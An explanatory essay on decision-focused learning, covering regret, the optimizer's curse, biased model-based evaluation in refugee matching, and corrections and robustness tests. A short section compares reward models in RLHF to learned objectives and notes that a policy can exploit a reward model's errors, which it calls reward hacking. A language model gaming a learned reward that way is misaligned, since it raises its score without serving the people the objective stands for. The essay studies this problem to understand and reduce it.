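# What decision-focused learning teaches about training models through downstream optimizers

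## Learning the objective that a solver will optimize

Decision-focused learning trains predictive models whose outputs feed an optimization problem. For example, a delivery company does not know this afternoon's travel times, so a model predicts the time on every road, and a routing program picks the route with the shortest predicted time. The usual practice is to train the model to predict travel times as accurately as possible. Decision-focused learning trains it so that the chosen routes turn out fast, even if the predicted times become less accurate. Researchers have applied the method in areas including power grids, investment portfolios and healthcare.

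In a predict-then-optimize pipeline, a model predicts the unknown numbers in an optimization problem, and a solver then chooses the decision. The solver has no access to the true values, so it optimizes the objective that the model supplies, including any errors. What goes wrong when a learned model supplies the objective, and does training the model on the optimizer's decisions fix it? The same question arises in training language models, where developers fit a model of human preferences and then optimize another model against it. It is easier to study in operations research, because past records often show the true values, which lets researchers calculate exactly how much a wrong prediction worsened the decision.

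### From prediction to regret

Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, gave the pipeline a notation that Liu (2026), in the tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning*, still uses. The decision-maker sees features x, such as the weather and the hour, but does not yet know the true cost vector c, here the travel time on each road. A model uses x to make a prediction ĉ of c. The decision is a vector w that marks the roads the driver will take. It must lie in the feasible set S, which contains every decision the constraints allow (here, every unbroken route from the depot to the customer). The solver w* is a function that takes a cost vector and returns a feasible decision that minimizes the total cost under that vector. So w*(ĉ) minimizes the predicted objective ĉ·w, the sum of the predicted times along the route. The true objective, c·w, measures how good the decision actually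 is.

Regret measures the damage:

regret = c·w*(ĉ) − c·w*(c)

The first term is the true cost of the chosen decision, and the second is the cost of the best decision given advance knowledge of c. Regret is never negative because no decision in S has a lower cost under c than w*(c). Both terms use the true costs, so the prediction affects regret only through the decision it leads to. If the model doubles every predicted travel time, the fastest route stays the same and so does the regret.

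Two assumptions simplify the problem. The first is that the constraints are known, so only the objective needs predicting. The survey *Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023) adopts this restriction because a model that also predicted the constraints could lead the solver to a decision that is impossible in reality, and regret has no agreed meaning for such a decision. The second assumption is that the objective is linear in c, so, as Liu explains, the decision-maker needs only the average of c given x.

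Regret compares the decision-maker with someone who has perfect foresight, which is a hard standard. Liu describes a driver with two routes, one that always costs 1 and one whose cost varies. Suppose the second costs 0 or 3 with equal probability, and x doesn't help predict which. Its average cost is 1.5, so the driver should take the first route, at a cost of 1. A driver with foresight would have a cost of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, or 0.5 on average. Even the best possible forecast therefore has an average regret of 0.5, and training can't reduce regret below that.

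### Two ways to train the model

Suppose the company has a file of past cases, each with its features xᵢ and the costs cᵢ that came to light afterwards. Two-stage training fits the model for accuracy first, typically by minimizing the squared difference between ĉᵢ and cᵢ, and hands the predictions to the solver afterwards. The solver plays no part in the fitting. Decision-focused learning uses the same file but chooses the model's weights to minimize the average of

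cᵢ·w*(ĉᵢ) − cᵢ·w*(cᵢ)

over all the cases. This is a bilevel optimization problem: the outer problem is the choice of weights, and its value depends on the solution of an inner problem, the one the solver works on. It is also expensive. Mandi and colleagues point out that training has to call the solver for every case on every pass through the data. And for many common problems the gradient of regret is zero or undefined, so researchers usually train on a surrogate loss, a smoother stand-in for regret.

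In *Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline*, Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe (2018) base the case for decision-focused learning on the fact that models of complex processes always make errors, and that the training loss determines where those errors fall. If a model could predict c perfectly, its regret would be zero and decision-focused learning would be unnecessary. Squared error penalizes a mistake by its size, wherever it occurs, whereas regret penalizes a mistake only if it changes the decision, and then by how much worse the new decision is.

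Accuracy and good decisions do not conflict in general. Lee, Jin and Lee (2026) stress in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* that with linear costs, minimizing squared error can also be consistent with reducing expected regret. The two aims conflict mainly when the model is misspecified, meaning that no model in the family exactly describes the process that generates the data. The standard example is a straight line fitted to a curved trend.

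### Two items, room for one

A small example from a survey by Mandi and colleagues shows how much the two criteria can differ. A knapsack has room for one of two items, whose true values are 2.5 and 3, so the second is the right choice. Because the aim here is to maximize value, each value enters the formula above as a negative cost. The table gives four possible predictions, the last two taken from a plot in the survey.

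| Predicted values | Squared error | Item chosen | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.8, 2.7) | 0.18 | first | 0.5 |
| (1, 9) | 38.25 | second | 0 |
| (2.5, 2) | 1 | first | 0.5 |
| (1.5, 3) | 1 | second | 0 |

The prediction (2.8, 2.7) misses each true value by only 0.3, for a squared error of 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. But it ranks the items in the wrong order, so the solver takes the first item, worth 2.5, instead of the second, worth 3. The prediction (1, 9) is a much worse estimate, missing by 1.5 and 6 for a squared error of 2.25 + 36 = 38.25, but it ranks the second item higher, so the solver chooses correctly. The first prediction therefore has higher regret (0.5 versus 0), even though its squared error is more than two hundred times smaller.

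Squared error measures how far a prediction lies from the true values, (2.5, 3). Regret depends only on which of the two predicted values is larger. The prediction (1, 9) therefore has the same regret as the truth, and regret gives no reason to correct it. But a shopkeeper who used the same model to set prices would be badly misled by a prediction of 9 when the true value is 3.

The example shows that the criteria can conflict, but not how often they do. Errors of 0.3 per item can reverse the order of two items only if their true values are within 0.6 of each other, so choosing the wrong one loses at most 0.6 in value. If the true values had been 2 and 4, the same errors would not have changed the choice.

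### Where the method came from

In 1997, before decision-focused learning had that name, Yoshua Bengio trained a neural network to predict financial prices, using the returns of a trading strategy based on the predictions as the training objective. Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017), in *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, cite that work as a predecessor and complain that almost everyone who followed it up had stayed within finance. They differentiated through the solver to calculate how a small change in the forecast would change the decision, and used the result in training. In their main test, on more than eight years of data from an electrical grid, a network forecast demand for the next 24 hours and a solver scheduled generation, with a shortage penalized a hundred times as heavily as an equal surplus. The network trained on scheduling costs forecast demand less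 accurately than one trained for accuracy, but its schedules scored 38.6% better. Later the same year, Elmachtoub and Grigas defined regret as a training loss for linear objectives (they call it the SPO loss, after their paper's title) and derived a convex surrogate for it. Wilder and colleagues extended the approach to discrete problems such as matching and called it decision-focused learning.

An experiment by Wilder and colleagues shows the same pattern as the two-item example at a realistic size. An advertiser chooses 10 of 100 channels to reach as many of 500 customers as possible. A one-layer network trained on decisions had about 17 times the squared error of an identical network trained for accuracy, yet its choices reached 73 customers on average, compared with 46 for the other network. A random forest, a more flexible type of model, did as well as the decision-trained network with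 ordinary two-stage training, so using a better predictor also worked in that case. In their matching task, however, the forest found 3.7 correct matches on average, while a two-layer network trained on decisions found 6.2.

### Reward models as learned objectives

Reinforcement learning from human feedback also gives a learned objective to an optimizer, which maximizes a reward instead of minimizing a cost. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements about which of two responses is better, and fit a reward model r(x, y), which scores a response y to a prompt x, so that the preferred responses score higher. Finally, in policy optimization, they train the language model, now called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.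 This step usually maximizes the average of r(x, y) minus a KL penalty, β·KL(π‖π_ref), where π is the policy, π_ref is a reference policy (often the model from the first step) and KL measures how far the policy's probabilities for its responses have moved from those of the reference. A larger coefficient β keeps the policy closer to the reference. The penalty is needed because a policy that maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The reward model corresponds to ĉ, and policy optimization to the solver. The usual method is a form of two-stage training, since developers fit the reward model by its prediction loss on the preference data and then optimize a policy on it (*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, 2025). Rewards now also come from programs that check answers in mathematics and coding, and from rubrics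 whose criteria a language model scores (*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026).

### Four places where an error can be exploited

An optimization process exploits an error when it uses the error to improve its score without improving the true objective. Two processes in decision-focused learning can do this. The solver searches over decisions, and the learner searches over predictions by adjusting the model's weights.

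The solver picks the option with the best predicted objective, which is often one the model has overrated. With the predictions (2.8, 2.7), it chose an item whose predicted value was 0.3 too high over one whose predicted value was 0.3 too low. Statisticians call the resulting shortfall from the predicted value the optimizer's curse. It affects both two-stage training and decision-focused learning, since in both a solver acts on predictions.

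A model trained on decisions can exploit any flaw in how the loss scores its predictions. Elmachtoub and Grigas give the example of a model that predicts a cost of zero for everything. Every feasible decision then has the same predicted cost, and if the loss breaks ties in the model's favour, regret is zero on every training case even though the model has learned nothing. They fixed this by scoring the model on the worst of the tied decisions.

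The approximate gradient introduces another error. Surrogate losses and similar approximations provide a usable training signal, but Lee and colleagues warn that they may deviate from true regret. Wilder and colleagues, for instance, add a quadratic term to a linear problem during training and drop it afterward, so the model learns from the decisions of a slightly different solver. The model can then improve on the approximation while regret stays the same or rises.

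The remaining place is the measure of decision quality, because the formula for regret needs the true c. Travel times can be looked up afterwards, but Liu lists cases in which the true costs are only partly observable. This is normal for human preferences. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) starts from the fact that nobody observes human reward directly, so a learned model has to stand in for it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the difference between the true reward and its stand-in the proxy gap. If the c in the formula is wrong, training on decisions steers them towards the optimum of the wrong objective, and a falling regret curve will not show the error.

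## How a solver selects for errors in a predicted objective

When a solver picks a decision whose value the model has overestimated, the outcome may be worse than the model predicted, and it may also be worse than that of the best available decision. The first gap is called the optimistic bias and the second is called regret.

### Disappointment without loss, and loss

In the examples here, the decision-maker maximizes value instead of minimizing cost. Smith and Winkler named the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their calculations. Suppose ten options are all worth exactly 0, and the decision-maker has an estimate of each, with an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages 1.54. A decision-maker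 who picks the option with the highest estimate still gets 0, so the optimistic bias averages 1.54. The regret is 0 because no other option is better. The average bias grows with the number of options, but more and more slowly, from 0.56 with two options to 0.85 with three and 1.03 with four.

Now suppose one option is worth exactly 1, and the decision-maker knows it. The other hundred are worth 0, and their estimates have the same random errors as before. The known option is chosen only if all hundred estimates fall below 1, which happens about 3 times in 100 million. The highest estimate averages about 2.5. The decision-maker almost always chooses a worthless option over the one worth 1, so the regret is about 1 and the optimistic bias about 2.5.

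Regret can also occur without optimistic bias. If a model predicts every option's value correctly except that of the best one, which it badly underestimates, the solver picks the second-best option, whose actual value matches the prediction.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, study companies that test several treatments and deploy the winner. They connect the two quantities with an identity:

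optimistic bias = regret + (highest estimate − true value of the best option)

With ten equal options, this is 1.54 = 0 + 1.54. With the hundred worthless options, it is 2.5 = 1 + (2.5 − 1).

The bias does not depend on the errors being normal. Jensen's inequality says that for a convex function f and a random quantity X, the average of f(X) is at least f(average of X). The maximum of several numbers is a convex function of those numbers. Write vᵢ for the true value of option i and v̂ᵢ for its estimate, and suppose each estimate is unbiased, meaning that it averages to vᵢ over repeated draws of the error. Then

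E[max v̂ᵢ] ≥ max E[v̂ᵢ] = max vᵢ

So the term in brackets in the identity is zero or more on average. Regret is never negative, so the optimistic bias, which is the sum of the two, is also zero or more on average. When the solver minimizes costs, the inequality reverses because the minimum is concave, and the predicted cost of the chosen decision tends to be too low.

The curse weakens when the options differ clearly in value. Smith and Winkler took three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with unit normal errors. At Δ = 1, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time and overrates the chosen one by 0.54 on average. At Δ = 3, those figures are 98% and 0.07. The 2006 paper gave much smaller biases, such as 0.22 at Δ = 1, because of a simulation error that Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. Ben-Haim's notes still show the old numbers.

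The bias also weakens when the options share their errors. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times out of four, so the higher estimate is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 too high on average. If the errors are always the same, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the bias averages 0. Smith and Winkler give the example of rival plans for developing one oil field, which may all rely on the same estimate of how much oil is there.

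### Only the difference between errors matters

Shared errors are harmless to regret for a reason that a short derivation makes exact. In the cost notation of the delivery example, where c holds the true costs and ĉ the predicted ones, add and subtract ĉ in the formula for regret:

regret = c·(w*(ĉ) − w*(c)) = (c − ĉ)·(w*(ĉ) − w*(c)) + ĉ·(w*(ĉ) − w*(c))

The last term compares two decisions under the predicted costs. It is never positive, because w*(ĉ) is the cheapest decision under ĉ. Dropping it leaves an upper bound. The product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), and no two feasible decisions lie further apart than diam(S), the diameter of the feasible set. So, as Liu shows,

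regret ≤ (c − ĉ)·(w*(ĉ) − w*(c)) ≤ diam(S)·‖ĉ − c‖

The middle expression is the amount by which the model underestimates the cost of the chosen decision, minus the amount by which it underestimates the cost of the best one. Suppose route A has a predicted time of 27 minutes and a true time of 30, while route B has a predicted time of 29 and a true time of 28. The solver picks A. The prediction is 3 minutes too low for A and 1 minute too high for B, so the middle expression equals 4 minutes. The bound drops the 2 minutes by which A was predicted to be faster. Subtracting them gives the regret, which is 4 − 2 = 2 minutes.

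Suppose both routes cross the same bridge, and the model underestimates the crossing by a further 20 minutes. The predicted times fall to 7 and 9 minutes, and the optimistic bias on route A rises from 3 minutes to 23. The solver still picks A and the regret is still 2 minutes, because the errors on the two routes, now 23 and 19, still differ by 4.

The outer bound, diam(S)·‖ĉ − c‖, includes the full error on the bridge, so it can be far larger than the actual regret. It guarantees that regret vanishes as ĉ approaches c, but not how fast that happens as data accumulate. The same argument covers policies that maximize a learned reward. But the guarantee requires ĉ to be close to c for every option the solver might choose. Accuracy on past records may not show this, because those records may contain very few cases of the options the solver will choose.

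### Grading a decision with the model that chose it

A delivery company can look up travel times on roads its driver did not take, but a resettlement agency that sends a refugee to one city never learns whether that person would have found work in another. To estimate how well a new assignment rule would perform, researchers therefore often fill in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions. In this method, called model-based evaluation, the model is often the same one whose predictions the solver has just optimized.

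*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) measures how common the practice is by surveying ten years of papers in *Management Science* that estimate a model, optimize a decision with it and report the improvement. A keyword search returned 875 papers, a language model narrowed them to 111, and the researchers read those and kept 55. Of the 55, 53 used a model to evaluate the decision, and 35 of those used the same model that had produced it. Only nine of the 53 gave a confidence interval for the improvement, and none of those intervals accounted for the optimization. The survey covers a single journal and counts the results that are open to the optimizer's curse, without establishing how many are wrong.

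Bastani and colleagues built an artificial version of refugee matching, in which no assignment is better than any other, to see how large the bias could be. They based it on a 2018 study by Bansak and colleagues, which proposed sending refugees to the American cities where a model predicts they are most likely to find work. In the simulation, the probability of employment is the average of a score for the refugee and a score for the location. Suppose two refugees have scores of 0.8 and 0.2, two cities have scores of 0.6 and 0.4, and one refugee goes to each city. Under both possible assignments, the expected number employed is half of 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.4, or 1. Expected employment is likewise the same for every assignment that fills all the places in the simulation. As with the ten equal options, the regret is therefore zero whatever the solver does, and any predicted gain is entirely optimistic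 bias.

Bastani and colleagues trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, assigned 1,000 new ones to 43 locations, and repeated the exercise 250 times. With gradient-boosted trees, the type of model used in the 2018 study, model-based evaluation showed false employment gains of around 60%. Published estimates of the gains for real refugees range from 22% to 75%. Two other types of model produced smaller false gains, but Bastani and colleagues warn that the ranking of the three types changes with the simulation's settings.

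They also graded each assignment with 250 models trained on resampled versions of the training data, a check another group had used. The bias was as large as before with regularized logistic regression, and smaller but still large with boosted trees. It mostly disappeared with random forests, though not in other versions of the simulation.

This kind of evaluation can show a large gain where there is none, but as Bastani and colleagues say, that doesn't mean that matching real refugees by algorithm fails. *Matchings, Predictions and Counterfactual Harm in Refugee Resettlement Processes* argues that for some groups of refugees, algorithmic matching may even do worse than an agency's existing practice.

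### Four reasons to trust the model

Researchers who use model-based evaluation tend to defend it by saying that the model is accurate, that the historical data came from random assignment, that the model family can represent the truth, or that they used separate data for choosing and for grading. Bastani and colleagues respond to these defenses with two small constructed examples.

Accuracy is the most common defence, and 25 of the 53 papers relied on it. In the first example, which uses illustrative numbers, the decision is a dose t between 0 and 1. The benefit rises in a straight line from 0 to a peak of 100 at t = 0.99, then drops to 0 at t = 1. Someone fits a straight line through the origin to unlimited data, with doses spread evenly over the range. The fitted line has a slope of 99.5 and a root mean squared error of about 6 on a scale of 100. The solver picks t = 1, where the line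 predicts 99.5 and the true benefit is 0, so the optimistic bias is 99.5 and the regret is 100. The average error is small because the line is badly wrong for only 1% of doses, but the solver picks from that 1%. Stability doesn't help, since with unlimited data every refit gives the same line.

If an agency sent the most employable refugees to one city, that city would look better than it is. Random assignment prevents this and makes the historical comparisons fair, but it doesn't make the model right about every option. The doses in this example were also random, and the line was still wrong at t = 1.

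The line fails because the model is misspecified. A model flexible enough to be correctly specified avoids the problem if it has enough data. When data is limited, flexible models need regularization, a penalty or averaging step that stops them from fitting noise, and regularization creates its own errors.

In the second example, an agency sends refugees to location A or location B, and nearly all of them go to B. Each refugee has a score x, which averages 0, and the true outcome is b·x plus noise in both locations. The model can represent this, but it also allows the effect of x to differ between locations. It has one coefficient for x everywhere and another for an extra effect of x in B. With so few refugees in A, the data determine only the sum of the two coefficients, which is b. Ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, splits the sum evenly and gives each b/2. The model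 then correctly predicts b·x for B, but it predicts only b·x/2 for A. For anyone with a negative x, the predicted outcome is better in A, so the solver sends all of them there. The model predicts an average gain of about 0.2b over all refugees, but the true gain is zero.

Sample splitting means training one model to choose the assignment and another, on separate data, to grade it. This corrects for random noise. If the decision-maker in the ten-option example re-estimated the winner on fresh data, the new estimate would average 0, the true value. But a second ridge regression on fresh data also splits b evenly, so it makes the same mistake about A and also predicts the false gain. In general, the bias of a separate grading model is its average error over the assignments that the solver chose. Splitting makes the grader's noise independent of the choice, but it doesn't remove errors that both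 models share.

In the ridge example, the false gain remains even with all four defences in place. The assignment is random, the model family contains the truth, the data are split, and the model is accurate and stable because almost everyone in the records went to B. The example is a worst case, however. Bastani and colleagues make assignments to location A rarer as the dataset grows, which keeps the bias from fading. If a fixed share of refugees went to A, a large enough dataset would remove the bias.

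### Checking the gains on real refugees

Observed outcomes provide a check that does not rely on the model. Inverse probability weighting uses only the refugees whom the agency happened to send where the algorithm would have sent them, and weights each by the inverse of the probability of that placement. If the agency sent one refugee in twenty to a city, each match there counts twenty times.

After Bastani and colleagues privately shared their criticism, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues applied this check to the data, models and assignments from the 2018 study and to a newer set-up covering all of 2016 (*Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, 2026). They also used an augmented version, which starts from the model's prediction for every refugee and uses the matches to correct the model's error. This version is reliable in large samples if either the placement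 probabilities or the model is right. A local variant replaces the historical probability with the share of matches observed in each location.

| Method | Gain, original set-up | Gain, newer set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 13.2 | 8.4 |
| Inverse probability weighting | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |
| Augmented weighting | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
| Augmented, local variant | 10.8 (1.1 to 20.6) | 8.6 (2.4 to 14.8) |

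The gains are in percentage points of employment, with 95% confidence intervals, and the actual employment rate was about 34% in both set-ups. Bansak and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's curse did not drive the original results. Their estimates support a real gain, because they are positive in all ten variations of the analysis and most of the intervals exclude zero. It is harder to tell how much the model exaggerated the gain, because an interval from −4.5 to 23.6 can't rule out an exaggeration of several points. The ten variations also reuse many of the same refugees, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten separate studies would be. In the least favourable variation, which pools the small locations of the newer set-up, inverse probability weighting gives a gain of 1.6 points, compared with 7.8 from the model.

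Bansak and colleagues suggest that regularization may have offset the solver's tendency to select overestimates. If it shrank the predicted differences between locations, their models would have underestimated outcomes for the best matches. In the ridge example, regularization instead creates a difference between locations where none exists. Its effect on the bias depends on which differences it shrinks, so a researcher can't assume in advance that it will prevent overestimates.

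### Correcting the estimate or changing the choice

Many corrections for the optimizer's curse adjust the winner's predicted value without changing which option wins. Subtracting 1.54 from the winning estimate in the ten-option example gives an unbiased forecast of 0. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, no correction was best for every purpose. Picking the highest uncorrected estimate gave the lowest regret because it uses all the data to find the winner. For forecasting the winner's performance, splitting the data worked best when the treatments were similar, and the uncorrected estimate worked best when they differed greatly. An unbiased forecast still helps a company decide whether a new treatment is worth the cost of switching, but corrections often make estimates noisier, which can hide a real improvement.

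Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The decision-maker states in advance how the true values are likely to be distributed, combines that prior with each estimate, and picks the option with the highest revised value. If the prior is right, the revised value of the chosen option has no optimistic bias. The revision can also change which option is picked when some estimates are noisier than others. In the earlier example of a known option worth 1 and a hundred rivals, if the decision-maker believes that the rivals' true values average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, Bayes' rule multiplies each noisy estimate by 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2. The highest estimate falls from about 2.5 to 0.5, and the known option wins. With a prior standard deviation of 1, the multiplier is 0.5, and the known option still loses about 90% of the time. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's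 Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, warn that Bayesian estimates may be especially sensitive to the prior after this kind of selection. To reduce that sensitivity, they propose adjusting the amount of shrinkage for each experiment.

Another approach calculates the bias and removes it. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) does this for costs. A decision's average cost on the data used to choose it is usually too low, because each record pulls the decision towards whatever would have suited that record. For each record, the formula multiplies how far the record shifts the fitted parameters by how much that shift lowers the cost measured on the same record. It then averages these products over the n records, divides by n, and adds the result to the measured cost.

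For example, a shop sets its stock to the average demand over 10 past days, and its cost is the squared difference between stock and demand. If demand has a variance of 100, the cost on those 10 days averages 90, but the expected cost on a new day is 110. The formula gives a bias of 2 × 100/10 = 20, which matches the gap. In practice the shop would have to estimate the variance from the same 10 days of records. The method works for both two-stage training and decision-focused learning, and it needs one fit, whereas leave-one-out cross-validation needs one for every record.

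The formula remains valid when the model is misspecified, but it requires that the cost vary smoothly with the model's parameters and that its matrix of second derivatives be invertible. Linear problems such as route choice fail this condition, so Iyengar and colleagues have to smooth them first. The method also needs each record to show what any decision would have cost. The shop's records do, because the day's demand determines the cost of every stock level, but a refugee's employment record shows the outcome in only one city.

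Robust optimization makes the objective more cautious before the solver runs. The solver then minimizes the worst average cost under any distribution close to the data, instead of the average cost on the data. Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023), in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, define closeness so that, with enough data, the predicted cost is very unlikely to be too low for any decision. They show that this adds close to the least caution needed for such a guarantee. Like the correction formula, their method assumes that the cost of every decision can be calculated from the data.

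For problems like refugee matching, inverse probability weighting is still the main safeguard against a biased model. It requires known placement probabilities, a nonzero chance of every placement the rule recommends, and test data not used to choose the rule. When all three hold, its estimate is free of systematic error even if the model is wrong. The estimate is noisy, though, because it uses only refugees whose actual placement matches the rule's recommendation. If an agency had placed refugees in 43 locations with equal probability, only about 23 in every 1,000 would match. Bastani and colleagues think the danger is greatest with a medium amount of data, such as the roughly 30,000 records in refugee matching. That can be enough data to make a biased model look convincing but too little for the weighted estimate to reveal the bias.

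*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) changes which assignment rule the solver picks. The method weighs a rule's expected gain against its expected z-score, which is the gain divided by the standard error that inverse probability weighting will have on the test data. A rule very different from past practice matches few past cases, so its standard error is large. The rule with the highest z-score therefore stays close to past practice and makes a small improvement that a test can confirm. Moving from there towards rules with larger expected gains always lowers the z-score, and the decision-maker chooses where to stop. The method needs the same known probabilities as the weighting. It also uses a predictive model to forecast each outcome, so a flawed model can still lead to a poor rule, but the rule is evaluated on real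 outcomes that the solver did not use.

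## Wrong predictions that produce right decisions

Prediction errors that leave the decision unchanged do not affect regret, so a model trained to minimize regret can make many different predictions without penalty. This freedom can help a simple model produce good decisions, but its predictions may be poor estimates of the actual costs.

### Cones of costs with the same best decision

Suppose a driver chooses between routes A and B. Each possible pair of travel times is a point on a plane, with A's time on one axis and B's on the other. The diagonal, where the two times are equal, splits the plane into a half where A is faster and a half where B is faster.

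Larger problems divide in the same way. With linear constraints, the feasible set is a shape with flat faces and a finite number of corners, and at least one corner is always optimal. Liu groups the cost vectors by the corner they make optimal. The group for corner wⱼ is its normal cone:

Nⱼ = {c : c·wⱼ ≤ c·w for every w in S}

Together, the cones cover every possible cost vector. The solver returns the same decision for every prediction inside a cone, so regret stays constant as the prediction moves within it. Regret can jump when the prediction crosses into another cone.

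Multiplying every cost by the same positive number never changes the decision, so these regions are cones and regret doesn't determine the scale of the predictions. The constraints can allow other changes that also leave the decision the same. In a common benchmark, every route across a 5-by-5 grid uses exactly eight roads, so adding 10 minutes to each road adds 80 minutes to every route and doesn't change the decision.

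Liu proves that regret never falls as an error grows in a fixed direction, so regret is still related to accuracy. But a prediction with zero regret can be anywhere in the cone of predictions that lead to the right decision.

### What the regret gradient leaves out

Lee and colleagues express this freedom as a formula for the gradient, which they use in a training method called PEAR. Let e = ĉ − c be the prediction error. If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient with respect to the prediction is e itself. Under certain conditions, the gradient of regret is

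P(ĉ − c), where P = H⁻¹ − H⁻¹Jᵀ(JH⁻¹Jᵀ)⁻¹JH⁻¹

Here the objective is the predicted linear costs plus a known curved part φ. H is the matrix of second derivatives of φ, and the rows of J are the binding constraints. The matrix P rescales the error according to the curvature and removes the part that can't affect the decision while those constraints bind.

By the chain rule, the regret gradient is −P, the sensitivity of the decision to the prediction, times the true marginal cost, ∇φ + c. At the solver's optimum, no permitted change lowers the predicted cost, so the predicted marginal cost, ∇φ + ĉ, must be a combination of the binding constraints' gradients, −Jᵀy. Subtracting the prediction error, e = ĉ − c, gives the true marginal cost, −Jᵀy − e. Multiplying this by −P leaves Pe, because PJᵀ = 0.

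In the earlier bridge example, routes A and B had predicted times of 27 and 29 minutes and true times of 30 and 28, so the errors are −3 and +1. To give the objective some curvature, we let the driver split trips between the routes and add a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared shares. With λ = 10, the solver sends 60% of trips by A. Since the shares must add up to 1, the only possible change is to move trips from one route to the other. P subtracts the average error, −1, from each error, leaving −2 and +2, and then divides by λ. The gradient is (−0.2, 0.2), so a training step raises A's predicted time and lowers B's by the same amount. If the model also underestimates the shared bridge by 20 minutes, the errors become −23 and −19. Their average is −21, so the gradient is unchanged and training on regret never corrects the bridge error.

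The formula works only if the problem has curvature and small changes leave the same constraints binding. Ordinary route and knapsack problems have no curvature, so Lee and colleagues add a quadratic penalty like the one above. The formula then applies to the smoothed problem rather than the original. If there is too little smoothing, the gradient is zero again. In the example, when λ is below 2, the solver sends every trip by A, and a small change in the prediction does not change that.

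The part that P removes is irrelevant only while the same constraints bind. On linear problems, Lee and colleagues add a little of it back to strengthen a weak training signal. In their most nonlinear knapsack setting, adding a component 5% as long as the gradient reduced normalized regret (total regret as a share of the total value of the best decisions) from 0.48% to 0.41%. Adding one half as long as the gradient raised it to 0.65%.

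### A poor fit with perfect decisions

Suppose one route costs 0, 0, 0 and 4 at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, where x might measure how bad the weather is, and an alternative always costs 1. The driver should take the alternative only at x = 3. The model is misspecified because it must predict the first route's cost with a straight line. The table compares three lines, with all figures averaged over the four cases.

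| Line | Squared error | Regret, alternative costs 1 | Regret, alternative costs 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x − 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2x − 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 5x − 10 | 31.5 | 0 | 0 |

The first line, the least-squares fit, predicts 1.6 at x = 2, so the driver pays 1 for the alternative when the first route would have cost nothing. The regret is 1 in one case out of four, or 0.25 on average. The second line predicts −4, −2, 0 and 2. These estimates are much worse, and two are negative, but they are below 1 in the first three cases and above 1 in the last, so every decision is right.

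If the alternative's cost rises to 2.5, the driver should still switch only at x = 3. The least-squares line predicts 2.8 there, so it now gives the right decision in every case. The second line predicts 2 there, so the driver takes a route that costs 4 instead of one that costs 2.5, losing 1.5 in one case out of four, or 0.375 on average.

The third line is the second multiplied by 2.5. It has zero regret in both situations, and for any other alternative cost between 0 and 4, because it predicts at most 0 where the true cost is 0 and more than 4 where the true cost is 4. With the alternative at 1, the second line also has zero regret, so training only on that problem does not favor the third line, which will still work when the alternative's cost changes.

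### Using the predictions for anything else

Training on decisions can remove regret while making the predicted value of those decisions less reliable. This matters because a manager might reasonably read the solver's predicted objective as a cost forecast. With the alternative route's cost at 1, the second line has zero regret, but it predicts an average cost of −1.25 for its chosen routes when the true average is 0.25, an optimistic bias of 1.5. The least-squares line makes worse decisions, but its bias is only 0.1.

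Training only on regret also makes the decision harder to audit. Liu describes a safety check based on the distance from a prediction to the nearest cone boundary. For predicted times of 27 and 29 minutes, that distance is 2/√2, or about 1.4. If the true average times are known to be within 1.4 of the prediction, route A must be the best choice. But training only on regret doesn't ensure that predictions are close to the true times. The model could multiply both predictions by ten, which would raise the distance to 14 without making the choice any safer.

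The scale of the predictions begins to matter when someone adds a known quantity in real units. Suppose two routes take 20 and 30 minutes, and a model predicts 200 and 300. The driver still takes the faster route. Roadworks then add a known 15 minutes to the first route, so the true times are 35 and 30. The solver compares 215 with 300 and still picks the first route, which is now 5 minutes slower. A new constraint can cause a similar failure if it forces the solver to compare options that made no difference to regret in training.

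### Tests of robustness and transfer

*On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning* (Farhat, 2023) was an early test of whether such models are fragile. It covered ten decision-focused methods and a two-stage baseline on three problems: a knapsack built from Irish electricity prices, a simulated investment portfolio, and shortest paths across map images from the video game *Warcraft*. Farhat shifted the models' inputs by small amounts in the direction that most increased either prediction error or regret. For the two-stage model, Farhat used only the first kind of shift, because that model has no decision loss from which to calculate the second.

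Good decisions that rested on inaccurate predictions tended to be more fragile. On the portfolio and map problems, the models predicted accurately and their decisions changed little. On the maps, the method with the largest prediction error was also the least robust to both kinds of shift, one targeting prediction error and the other targeting regret. On the knapsack problem, every model had large prediction errors, and the results were mixed. The models with the lowest initial regret were the most robust to the shift targeting prediction error but the least robust to the one targeting regret.

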